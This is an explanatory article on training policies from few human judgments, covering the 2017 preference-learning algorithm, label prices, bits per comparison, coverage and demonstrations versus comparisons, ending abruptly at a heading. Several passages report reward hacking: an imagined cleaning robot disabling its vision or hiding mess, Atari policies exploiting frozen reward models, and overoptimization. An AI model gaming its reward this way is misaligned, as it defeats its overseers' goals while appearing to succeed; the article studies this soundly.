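# Learning policies from few human judgments: comparisons, demonstrations and reward-free training

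## Training a policy without a reward function

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. A system observes its surroundings, takes an action, observes the result, and receives a number called the reward. For example, a robot arm might receive a reward of 1 each time it sets a cup on a shelf. The system chooses its actions using a rule called its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over a run, or episode. The reward is normally the only part of this procedure that defines the task.

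The method works well when someone can write the reward as a formula or a few lines of code, but many goals are hard to write this way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, such as camera pixels and joint angles, and it is unclear what function would separate a good scrambled egg from a burnt one.

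A rough reward formula causes its own problems, because training finds whatever behaviour scores highest under the formula, intended or not. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess. It could earn that reward by disabling its own vision or covering the mess with something opaque. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way, because the formula does not account for the vase.

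People can supply the goal in other ways. Someone can perform the task and give the system a recording, called a demonstration, to imitate or learn from. Or someone can watch two pieces of the system's behaviour and say which is better. This answer is called a comparison or preference label. Both methods require human time, which usually costs far more than simulated experience. A training run's feedback budget is the number of judgments, or hours of human time, available for it.

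### Two meanings of "reward-free"

Researchers use "reward-free" for two situations. In the first, nobody has written a reward function, and the system learns its goal from people. In the second, the system explores with no reward from a formula or from people, and is given a goal afterwards.

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) formalized the second situation in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. In an exploration phase, the system moves through an environment and records what follows each action. It then receives a reward function and must compute a near-optimal policy from the recordings alone. One round of exploration can therefore serve many goals. This is usually called reward-free exploration. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) use the similar term "reward-free learning" to mean replacing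 the reward with a fixed internal measure, such as surprise or a count of visits to each state.

The two situations can also follow one another. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) proposes a procedure in which the system first collects pairs of trajectories (records of the observations and actions in a run) without human input. People then compare the pairs, and the system estimates a reward from their answers and trains a policy on that estimate. So a system described as learning "without rewards" may have used thousands of human labels or none.

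### The problem as posed in 2016

Amodei and colleagues listed five research problems about accidents in machine learning, one of which concerned an objective that takes too much effort to evaluate often. They call this problem "scalable supervision" in the abstract and "scalable oversight" in the body. In their example of a cleaning robot, the real objective might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the office in detail. The user can't do this for every training episode, so training relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible or whether the user seems happy on walking in. These checks track the real objective imperfectly, since a robot could pass them by sweeping a mess under the rug.

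"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" frames the problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system observes its true reward on only a small fraction of episodes or timesteps but is evaluated on the reward from all of them. In one version, the episodes with a visible reward are chosen at random. In the "active" version, the system requests the rewards that would be most useful for learning. A simple baseline discards every unlabelled episode and learns from the rest, which is generally very slow. The research question is how close a system can come to the speed of full labelling by also using the unlabelled episodes.

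They suggested, among other things, training a model on the labelled episodes to predict the reward, and using its predictions for the other episodes. They also proposed a series of increasingly difficult experiments. The first was a pole-balancing task with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes. The next used Atari games, where a few well-chosen requests for the reward might reveal the scoring rule. After those came harder tasks in which a human would provide the rewards directly.

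The framework assumes that the hard-to-obtain evaluation is correct. This assumption is weaker when the evaluation is a quick human judgment.

### Learning from comparisons before deep learning

By 2012 two groups had trained policies from comparisons on small problems. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was motivated by swarm robotics, where the designer wants a collective behaviour but can neither state a reward for the single robot nor demonstrate what it should do. The designer can still rank the behaviours the robots produce. The algorithm shows an expert a whole trajectory, and the expert says whether it is better than the best one so far. The algorithm uses the answer to update its estimate of how the expert values trajectories, then uses that estimate to choose the next candidate. On two simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and setting drug doses for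 a cancer patient, it took about 15 rounds to match inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers a reward from an expert's demonstration.

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli asked an expert only to say which of two short runs from the same starting state looked more like the target behaviour. They used the answers to update a probability distribution over policies, without estimating a reward. The method worked on four standard control problems, including balancing a bicycle.

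In both sets of experiments, a simulated annotator (a program working from a known goal) answered the questions instead of a person. The policies were tiny by later standards, with between 12 and 397 adjustable numbers. Both papers showed that comparisons carry enough information to find a good policy in a small space, but did not show whether the approach would work with real people and large neural networks.

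### The 2017 algorithm

Christiano and colleagues, working at OpenAI and DeepMind, took up both questions. Their system has two neural networks. One is the policy. The other is a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour and whose training data are human judgments. Training runs as a loop:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts.
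2. A program cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the policy's recent runs and sends them to a person. The person picks one clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the comparisons.
4. The adjusted reward model goes back to step 1, the policy changes, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

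The steps run asynchronously. Labelling starts with the behaviour of an untrained policy, which supplied a quarter of all comparisons in the robot tasks, and slows as training continues. The program favoured pairs for which predictions differed across several copies of the reward model. This improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others.

The link between scores and human answers is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one item depends on the difference between two scores. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two clips, and $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the reward model's score of the observation and action at time $t$. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is

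$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Suppose the scores in the first clip sum to 2 and those in the second sum to 1. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is then $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 7.39/10.11$, or about 73%. Sums of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the sums. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the reward, so the researchers rescaled the scores before training the policy on them.

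To fit the model, training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the predictions match the recorded answers:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big[\, y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p) \,\big]$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance, from the formula above, that the person prefers the first clip of a pair, and $y$ is the person's answer: 1 for the first clip, 0 for the second, and one half for a tie. In the example above, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if the person chose the second. The loss is much larger when the answer contradicts a confident prediction, so a single careless click could change the scores a lot. To limit this effect, the researchers assumed a 10% chance that any answer is random, which lowers the 73% to about 71% and keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%.

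The model scores every moment in a clip, but the person judges only the clip as a whole. The model therefore has to infer which moments made a clip better from many overlapping comparisons. Summing the scores in the formula also assumes that people do not care when in the clip the good thing happens.

### What the 2017 experiments found

Most of the tests used tasks that do have a reward function, which the researchers hid from the system and used only for scoring. To avoid revealing the reward indirectly, they also blacked out the score on the Atari screens and stopped episodes from ending when a robot fell over, since an early ending would have shown that falling is bad. Contractors received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds per answer on average. Each experiment used between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

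| Task | Human comparisons | Who judged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Contractors; an author on two tasks | Typically only slightly less effective than simulated answers |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors | Substantial learning on most games, with large differences between them |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Authors | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
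| Two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Authors | Moves forward on one leg |
| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | about 1,300 | Authors | Stays level for much of an episode |

On the robot tasks, training with 700 labels nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1,400 labels from a simulated annotator, the system did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also rewarded the steps leading up to success. Human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as simulated ones, except for a four-legged robot that did better with human labels, apparently because the annotators were instructed to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

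The Atari games were harder. A given number of human labels often worked only about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. With human labels, the system never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. In Enduro, the system did better with human labels than a comparable learning algorithm did with the true reward, because random exploration seldom gets past another car and the judges rewarded any progress towards passing one.

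The Atari figures support the abstract's claim that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's experience. Each comparison shows two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons cover 275,000 steps, about 0.55% of the 50 million in a run. The researchers estimated that such a run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labelling at the US minimum wage, and concluded that further savings on labels were already bringing diminishing returns. That conclusion holds when judges need no expertise and only a few seconds per answer, but it would not carry over to a task where only a physician or a senior programmer can tell which result is better.

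Collecting new labels throughout training matters as much as the formula used to learn the reward. When the researchers collected all the labels at the start, the learned reward captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely. The early clips contained too little of the behaviour that the later policy would produce.

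The human results warrant some caution. Each human curve comes from a single run, while those for the simulated annotator average three or five, and reinforcement learning varies a good deal from run to run. The contractors' instructions also nearly spelled out the hidden reward. For one robot, they were told that the centre of its body should move to the right as fast as possible. Those experiments show that comparisons can transmit a goal somebody could have written down. The backflip is better evidence for goals nobody can write down, since it had no obvious formula, but the researchers gave the labels themselves and judged success by watching. A four-second judgment of a clip is also much closer to the easily obtained signals in the 2016 paper than to its example of a user who inspects the office for hours.

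### From clips to language models

The same loop became reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models on human judgments. The policy is now the language model, the situation is a user's prompt, and the behaviour is the model's response. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce demonstrations written by people. A person then reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices using the same Bradley–Terry formula, but with one score for the whole response instead of a sum over moments. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that score well.

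Labelling and training are often less closely linked than in 2017. According to Zhan and colleagues, most of the preference data for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 language model, came from crowdsourced prompts and from policies that existed before the reinforcement learning began, so most of the labelling did not depend on the later training. *Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper on replacing part of the human feedback with judgments from an AI system, connects RLHF to the problem of 2016 by pointing out that the reward during training already comes from a model of human preferences rather than from a person watching, which is a first step towards scaled supervision. In robotics, *CRED* (2026) still learns a reward from pairwise comparisons of trajectories and then optimises behaviour against it.

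### The decisions a fixed budget forces

In the Atari experiments, five hours of judges' time yielded about 5,000 comparisons. If each comparison takes a minute because the judge has to read two long responses, five hours yields only 300. Anyone with limited judging time therefore has to start by estimating what can be learned from the number of comparisons available, given how complicated the goal is and how often the judges err.

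The next step is to divide the hours between demonstrations and comparisons, based on whether anyone can perform the task and how much people can convey in an hour of each. Where both are available, the demonstrations usually go first and the comparisons refine the result. Before anyone labels anything, the system should gather varied experience on its own, since people can only judge behaviour that it has produced. Coverage is how well the judged behaviours represent those of the final policy, and the endless Pong rallies are an example of poor coverage.

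Once the budget-holder has a stock of behaviour, they choose which pairs to show, a step called query selection, and then fit a reward model to what may be only a few hundred answers. A language model acting as an AI judge might supply more labels, if enough human ones remain to check it against. The policy then trains on the learned reward. Somebody has to decide when to stop, because beyond a certain point the score can keep rising while real quality falls, which is called overoptimization. Finding that point takes fresh human judgments of the finished policy's behaviour, so the budget-holder has to reserve time for them at the start, before training uses up the five hours.

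## How much a feedback budget can teach

Four things limit what a training run can learn from a feedback budget of, say, $10,000 or a hundred hours of judges' time. The price of a label determines how many the money buys. Each label carries little information. Estimates made from noisy labels improve slowly as more are collected. And labels for one kind of behaviour may reveal nothing about another kind, however many there are. A larger budget eases the first three limits, but it eases the fourth only if the extra labels go to behaviour that nobody has judged yet.

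### What a label costs

The price of a human label is mostly the hourly wage multiplied by the time an answer takes. At the cheap end, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues paid crowdworkers £9 an hour to decide whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants (*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, 2026). *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) gives prices for a similarly quick job, in which three crowdworkers labelled the opinions in each short text.

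Comparing two responses from a language model takes more reading and costs more. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) puts the general price of a human label at $0.50 to $1.00 and cites $0.67 for one preference label bought through Google Cloud. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) bases a higher figure on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 samples, or at least $1.33 per sample. Judgments that need skill or an explanation cost the most. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), annotators who compared pieces of code and wrote down their reasons earned about €15 an hour and were expected to finish six pairs in that time, or about €2.50 per pair.

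| Item | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Human yes/no label on a short comment | $0.083 | Hakimi and colleagues |
| Three crowdworkers' labels on one text | £0.41 | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |
| Human comparison of two responses | $0.67 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Human comparison of two responses | $1.30–1.55 | Banerjee and colleagues |
| Human comparison of two pieces of code, with reasons | about €2.50 | *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* |
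| GPT-5.2 label on a short comment | $0.001 | Hakimi and colleagues |
| GPT-4o preference label | $0.0011 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Conversation and comparison, both produced by open models | $0.010–0.019 | Banerjee and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 Pro label using 10,000 tokens | $0.36 | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |

Qualified judges can cost several times more than these human figures. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the labelling company set rates of $28 to $90 an hour, depending on the annotator's country and education. The evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) needed just under a minute to judge a conversation and about five more minutes to explain their judgment. At those hourly rates, the judgment alone would cost $0.44 to $1.43, and the judgment with its explanation $2.80 to $9.

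Most AI labels are tens to hundreds of times cheaper than human ones, although labels from the largest commercial models cost nearly as much as those from crowdworkers. Price alone doesn't establish whether AI labels are good enough to replace human ones.

Human labels also cost far more than the computing needed to train on them. Raghavendra and colleagues make this point in an appendix but understate the computing cost. They price a graphics processor at $1.75 an hour and report that fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 examples took about an hour. That works out at $0.000175 per example, not the $0.00001 given in the appendix. A human label at $0.50 still costs nearly 3,000 times as much as the computing. A GPT-4o preference label costs only about six times as much, so computing is a significant part of the cost of training on AI labels.

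Little public information exists about how many human labels commercial developers buy. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one and says the whole process costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or millions. $500,000 would buy about 385,000 comparisons at $1.30 each, or about 55,000 at $9 each. He adds that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

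Published projects vary widely in size. The largest human-labelled training sets in the experiments by Banerjee and colleagues held 12,000 comparisons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* drew on 3,603 annotators in five countries. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled 40 million preference pairs and trained reward models on 26 million of them. Human annotators took part only in the first stage, which gathered about one million pairs, and language models labelled many of those too. A dataset's size can be a poor guide to how much human judgment went into it.

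### How much information an answer carries

A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit, the information in the result of a fair coin toss. Mistakes reduce this. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and the judge is right with probability $p$, an answer carries $1 - H(p)$ bits, where

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

$H(p)$ is the uncertainty that remains after the judge answers. A judge who is right 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty and so supplies 0.53 bits of information. A judge who is right 75% of the time supplies only 0.19 bits, about a third as much, and one who is right half the time supplies none.

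At four seconds an answer, about the pace of the 2017 contractors, a judge gives 900 answers an hour, which carry about 480 bits at 90% accuracy and 170 bits at 75%. Ibarz and colleagues gave the rate as "a few hundred bits per hour" without showing a calculation, and the two figures bracket that estimate well. Slower judgments bring the rate down quickly:

| What the judge compares | Time per answer | Answers per hour | Bits per hour at 90% accuracy | Bits per hour at 75% accuracy |
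|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short video clips | 4 seconds | 900 | 480 | 170 |
| Responses in a conversation | 57 seconds | 63 | 34 | 12 |
| Long texts | 5 minutes | 12 | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| Two attempts at a long agent task | 8 hours | 0.125 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The 8 hours in the last row is a plausible assumption. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. For GPT-4, released in 2023, it was 3.5 minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts it at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, though METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Checking work is usually faster than doing it. If checking takes a quarter of the time, a judge needs four hours for each attempt at a 16-hour task and eight hours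 to compare two. A 40-hour week then yields five answers and fewer than three bits. Comparing Atari clips for the same 40 hours would yield about 19,000 bits at the same accuracy.

Without an answer key, nobody can measure a judge's accuracy directly, but agreement between judges gives a rough idea of whether 75% and 90% are realistic. If two judges are each right with probability $p$ and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, the chance that both are right or both are wrong. *Human or Synthetic?* reports that two of its authors labelled the same 50 comparisons for each of two tasks, agreeing on 80% of those about helpfulness and 60% of those about summaries. These rates correspond to accuracies of about 89% and 72%. The paper also cites an agreement rate of 63% for an earlier, widely used set of helpfulness comparisons, which corresponds to about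 75%. Fifty comparisons is a small sample, and people may disagree because they want different things, not because one of them has made a mistake. In that case there is no single reward to recover, and the calculation makes the data look better than they are.

Accuracy also depends on the pair. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) measured how often one person's rating gave the same winner as a full panel's. They matched 76–78% of the time when an AI model had rated the two responses far apart, but only 49–52% of the time, about chance, when the AI ratings were close. Choosing pairs carefully can therefore raise the information in each answer, though never above one bit.

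These rates limit what any learning method can do, because $k$ bits can distinguish at most $2^k$ possibilities. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of 20 features and each weight takes one of 16 levels. Specifying the weights takes 4 bits each, or 80 bits in all. At 75% accuracy, no method can reliably identify them from fewer than about 420 answers, which take half an hour to collect with short clips or 35 hours with long texts. A neural reward model has far more parameters, so human answers can't determine most of them. Those parameters have to be set some other way, such as by earlier training on other data.

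One way around the ceiling is to ask for more than a binary choice. An answer on an eight-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", could carry up to three bits. According to Lambert, some early language-model projects collected such answers but reduced them to binary choices before training, discarding the extra information. A demonstration can carry much more information than a comparison, since it records what a person did at every step.

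### How error falls as labels accumulate

Counting bits shows what is impossible, but not how accurate a fitted reward model will be. The simplest case is a reward that is linear in $d$ features, such as a robot's speed, its smoothness and its distance from obstacles. The unknowns are the $d$ weights, which form a vector $\theta$. For a comparison of two behaviours, let $x$ be the first behaviour's features minus the second's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers the first behaviour is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta \cdot x})$.

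Each answer is a noisy measurement of $\theta$ along the direction $x$. Averaging $m$ noisy measurements of a single quantity gives an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$. Here $n$ answers are spread over $d$ unknowns, so each unknown gets the equivalent of about $n/d$ measurements, and the error scales as $\sqrt{d/n}$.

The standard theory of maximum likelihood, the fitting method behind the cross-entropy loss, gives the constant as well. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $xx^\top$ over the comparisons, and suppose that $p(1-p)$ is roughly the same value $w$ for all of them. When $n$ is large, the covariance of the estimated weights is about $(nw\Sigma)^{-1}$. For a new pair of the same kind, the average squared error in the predicted score difference is then

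$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma\,(nw\Sigma)^{-1}\right) = \frac{d}{wn}$$

Since $p(1-p)$ is never more than 1/4, the typical error is at least $2\sqrt{d/n}$.

If a reward has 50 features and the true score difference between two behaviours is 1, 73% of answers should favour the better one. With 500 comparisons, the typical error in the estimated difference is 0.63, and the model could easily predict anywhere from 59% to 84%. With 5,000 comparisons, the error falls to 0.20 and the range narrows to 69–77%. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, so reaching 0.10 takes 20,000. At $1.30 per comparison, the three datasets cost $650, $6,500 and $26,000.

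A better estimate of the reward doesn't necessarily produce a better policy, and with few labels, training can make the policy worse. Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model, on human comparisons of summaries. They used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred summaries, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Before this training, an AI judge preferred the model's summaries to reference summaries 41% of the time. After training on 230 comparisons, worth about $300, the rate fell to 20%. It took about 6,000 comparisons to return to the starting rate and 12,000 to reach 53%.

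The results suggest that a small training set can damage a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. Two other models, which could hardly summarise before training, showed no such decline, but they barely improved until the budget reached $13,000. Each result averages only two training runs.

### Learning from one bit per episode

Judges often give a single answer about a whole run, without saying how much better it was or which steps mattered. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, asked whether a system can find a near-optimal policy from such feedback. In each of $K$ rounds, their algorithm runs two policies from the same starting state and receives one binary label but no rewards for individual steps.

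They proved that the total regret, which is the two policies' shortfall from the best one summed over all rounds, grows more slowly than $K$. The average shortfall per round therefore goes to zero as $K$ grows, and $K$ bits are enough to approach the best policy. The proof assumes that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward and the environment's dynamics satisfy mathematical smoothness conditions.

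The guaranteed speed depends on how smooth they are. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound on total regret is $K$ raised to the power

$$1 - \frac{(\beta-1)^2}{2\beta(\beta+1)}$$

where $\beta > 1$ is larger for smoother problems. As $\beta$ grows, the power approaches 1/2. The average shortfall then falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$, and halving it takes four times the labels, as in the linear case. At $\beta = 3$ the power is 5/6, and halving the bound takes 64 times the labels. This is the most the algorithm could need under the assumptions, and a real task may need far fewer.

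### When comparisons can stand in for rewards

Comparisons contain less information than numerical rewards, since anyone who knows the rewards can work out the comparisons. It might seem that learning from comparisons needs a theory and algorithms of its own. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, showed that often it doesn't. They placed an interface between the human judges and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm:

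1. The interface keeps a set of all the reward functions that are consistent with the answers so far. It also stores one trajectory from a random policy as a reference.
2. When the learning algorithm requests the reward of a new trajectory, the interface checks how much the functions in the set disagree about it. If they nearly agree, it returns their value and asks nobody.
3. If they disagree, people compare the new trajectory with the reference many times. The interface converts the share of favourable answers into a reward difference, so that under the Bradley–Terry model a share of 73% becomes a difference of 1.
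4. The interface removes the functions that don't fit the new value.

The learning algorithm needs no more experience of the environment than it would with a true reward. The number of questions depends on the reward's complexity and how precisely the algorithm must estimate it, but doesn't grow with the amount of experience. This is the theoretical counterpart of the 2017 Atari result, where people judged under 1% of what the system did.

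The result rests on three assumptions. The true reward must belong to a class of functions that the designer has specified in advance. The learning algorithm must tolerate small errors in the reward, as most do. The designer must also know the link function, the curve that turns a score difference into a probability of preference, and this curve must never become flat.

The assumption about the link function is the most demanding. Wang and colleagues proved that if the link function is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to identify, even with only two candidate functions. The same is true if judges always pick the better option. For example, a robot can take a safe route, which always ends in outcome B, or a risky one, which ends in A half the time and in C otherwise. Judges prefer A to B and B to C. If the hidden scores of A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0, the safe route is better. If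 they are 1, 0.1 and 0, the risky route is better. Judges who never err give the same answers in both cases. Judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model would choose A over B 52% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second, so the gap between the two scores can be estimated from how often they choose A.

So the method depends on people being inconsistent in a known way, which real judges may not be. Someone who sees the same pair twice will probably repeat their first answer, so the repeated comparisons should come from different people. Those people may not share the same reward function.

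The guarantee can also be very loose. The bound on the number of questions contains the factor $1/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the lowest slope of the link curve. If the total rewards of two runs can differ by 10, the Bradley–Terry curve has a slope of about 0.000045 at its flattest point, and the factor is nearly 500 million. The theorem is good evidence that comparisons pose no new obstacle in principle, but it doesn't help estimate how many labels to buy.

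Human preferences can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no reward function can represent. For such cases, Wang and colleagues look for the von Neumann winner rather than the best policy. This is a possibly randomised policy that judges would prefer to any alternative at least half the time. They show that finding it amounts to solving a two-player game.

### Why coverage matters

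The calculation for a linear reward assumed that the trained policy behaves like the examples people judged. Training changes the policy, though, so this assumption usually fails. Consider a delivery robot whose reward depends on its speed and on how close it passes to people:

$$r = a \cdot \text{speed} + b \cdot \text{closeness}$$

Suppose that the robot stays two metres from everybody in every clip the judges see. The clips differ only in speed, and the judges prefer the faster ones. Because closeness is the same in both clips of every pair, $b$ cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula, and even a hundred thousand labels would leave it completely undetermined. Most fitting methods would then leave it near zero. A policy trained on this reward learns to go faster by brushing past people, because the reward model does not penalise it for doing so.

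Now suppose that 1% of the pairs do differ in closeness. Then only 50 of the 5,000 comparisons carry information about $b$, so the error in $b$ is about ten times what it would be if every pair did. Reducing the error tenfold would take 100 times as many labels of the same kind, or a better choice of clips.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) quantify this idea in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They describe each response by its features and measure how much the features vary under a given policy. Their coverage number $C$ is the largest ratio, across all directions in feature space, of the variance of the target policy's responses to the variance of the judged responses. A low $C$ means good coverage. In the robot example, if closeness varies as much under the target policy as it does within the informative 1% of pairs, $C$ is about 100. If closeness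 varies under the target policy but never in the judged clips, $C$ is infinite.

A proof shows that when all the comparisons come from the starting policy, no method can guarantee an error in the weights below roughly $\sqrt{dC/n}$. Poor coverage therefore multiplies the number of labels needed by $C$, which is high for a language model that rarely produces the kind of response people want.

The main result concerns on-policy data, meaning comparisons between responses from the current policy. The algorithm collects a batch of comparisons, updates the policy by DPO, and collects the next batch from the updated policy. If the first batch is large enough, the update moves the policy closer to the target, and its new responses cover the target better. The next batch is then more informative and makes the next update more accurate. The error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches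 a floor set by the batch size.

Training only on comparisons from the starting policy takes about $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels to reach error $\varepsilon$. On-policy training takes about $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ or $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ labels, whichever is larger, where $R$ is the maximum distance between the target's weights and the starting policy's. With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first method takes 100,000 labels and on-policy training takes about 3,900. These figures leave out constants and some logarithmic factors, so only their ratio is meaningful, and even the ratio is rough.

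The proof also assumes a simplified policy, linear in its features, and judges whose answers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If the judges are systematically wrong, the policy converges on their errors. Kim and colleagues report that on-policy training also did better in experiments on practical language-model tasks.

Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful Atari training runs, froze them, and trained new policies against them from scratch. In Hero, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, the new policies did much worse than those trained with continuing feedback, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. The new policies exploited loopholes in the frozen models, so the predicted reward rose while the game score fell. When labelling continued during training, judges saw such behaviour soon after it became common and marked it down.

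On-policy labels are harder to buy than a ready-made dataset because they lose value as the policy changes. Lambert describes a typical contract in which the vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer discards more of the early batches because of quality problems, and hopes the model will visibly improve by the fourth or fifth week. Vendors schedule their annotators weeks ahead, so a team whose model isn't ready can't easily postpone, and may end up paying for comparisons of responses from a model it has no confidence in.

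The analysis by Kim and colleagues suggests using many labels in the early rounds of such a schedule because coverage is still poor, fewer in the middle rounds, and a large batch again in the last round to make the final estimate precise.

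## Choosing between demonstrations and comparisons

On many tasks, the people who provide comparisons could spend some of their time giving demonstrations instead, which record every decision they make. But a demonstration takes much longer than a comparison, and people make mistakes while performing a task that they would notice while watching it.

### One model for both kinds of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both kinds of feedback as noisy choices. Someone who answers a comparison picks one of two behaviours on a screen. Someone who gives a demonstration picks one behaviour from everything they could have done, although nobody lists the alternatives. In both cases, the person tends to pick an option with a high reward but sometimes slips. If $C$ is the set of options and $r(c)$ is the total reward of option $c$, the chance that the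 person picks $c^*$ is

$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c^*))}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c))}$$

The rationality coefficient $\beta$ describes how reliably the person picks the best option. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and when $\beta$ is large the person almost always picks the best option. With two options and $\beta = 1$, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

A learner uses the formula in reverse, starting with many possible reward functions and giving more weight to those under which the person's choice was likely. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that crosses a room with a rug. The unknowns are how much the person cares about keeping off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching a goal. If the person prefers a path around the rug to a path over it, the learner can discard the rewards under which walking on the rug is good. If both paths end at the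 goal, the comparison gives no information about how much the person values the goal. If the person instead demonstrates the path around the rug, the learner can also discard the rewards under which the goal is bad, because the person could have stopped somewhere else.

The weakness of a demonstration is that the learner has to guess what else the person could have done. Suppose someone steers a robot with a joystick that can't move it diagonally. A learner that assumes diagonal moves were possible will wrongly infer that the person prefers zigzag paths.

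### What ten minutes of a person's time buys

Suppose a machine has ten switches and therefore $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ settings, one of which is best. A demonstration of the best setting carries up to $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits. If the demonstration takes ten minutes, the same time allows 150 comparisons at four seconds each. Those carry up to 150 bits if the judges are always right, about 80 bits if they are right 90% of the time, and 28 if they are right 75% of the time.

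How useful those bits are depends on the task. If each switch affects the result separately, a judge can compare two configurations that differ in a single switch. The budget allows 15 such comparisons per switch. If each judgment is right 75% of the time, taking the majority answer for each switch gets all ten right 84% of the time. A demonstrator who sets each switch correctly 90% of the time gets all ten right in only 35% of attempts.

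But if the machine runs only when all ten switches are right, any two wrong settings look equally bad. The 150 comparisons can show at most 300 of the 1,024 possible settings, so even perfect judges have only a 29% chance of seeing the one that works. A single correct demonstration would show it. Many robot tasks have the same problem at first. For example, if an untrained arm never touches the cup, its clips don't differ in any way worth judging.

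When comparisons do separate good behaviour from bad, we can weigh them against demonstrations by the bits each provides per minute of human time. If comparisons are 90% accurate, a 10-bit demonstration carries as much information as 19 of them. The demonstration is then the better use of time if it takes less than 75 seconds when comparisons take four seconds each, or less than 19 minutes when they take a minute each. This calculation somewhat undervalues demonstrations because it counts only information about the goal. A demonstration also shows how to reach the goal, which the policy would otherwise have to discover by trial and error.

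### How human error changes the choice

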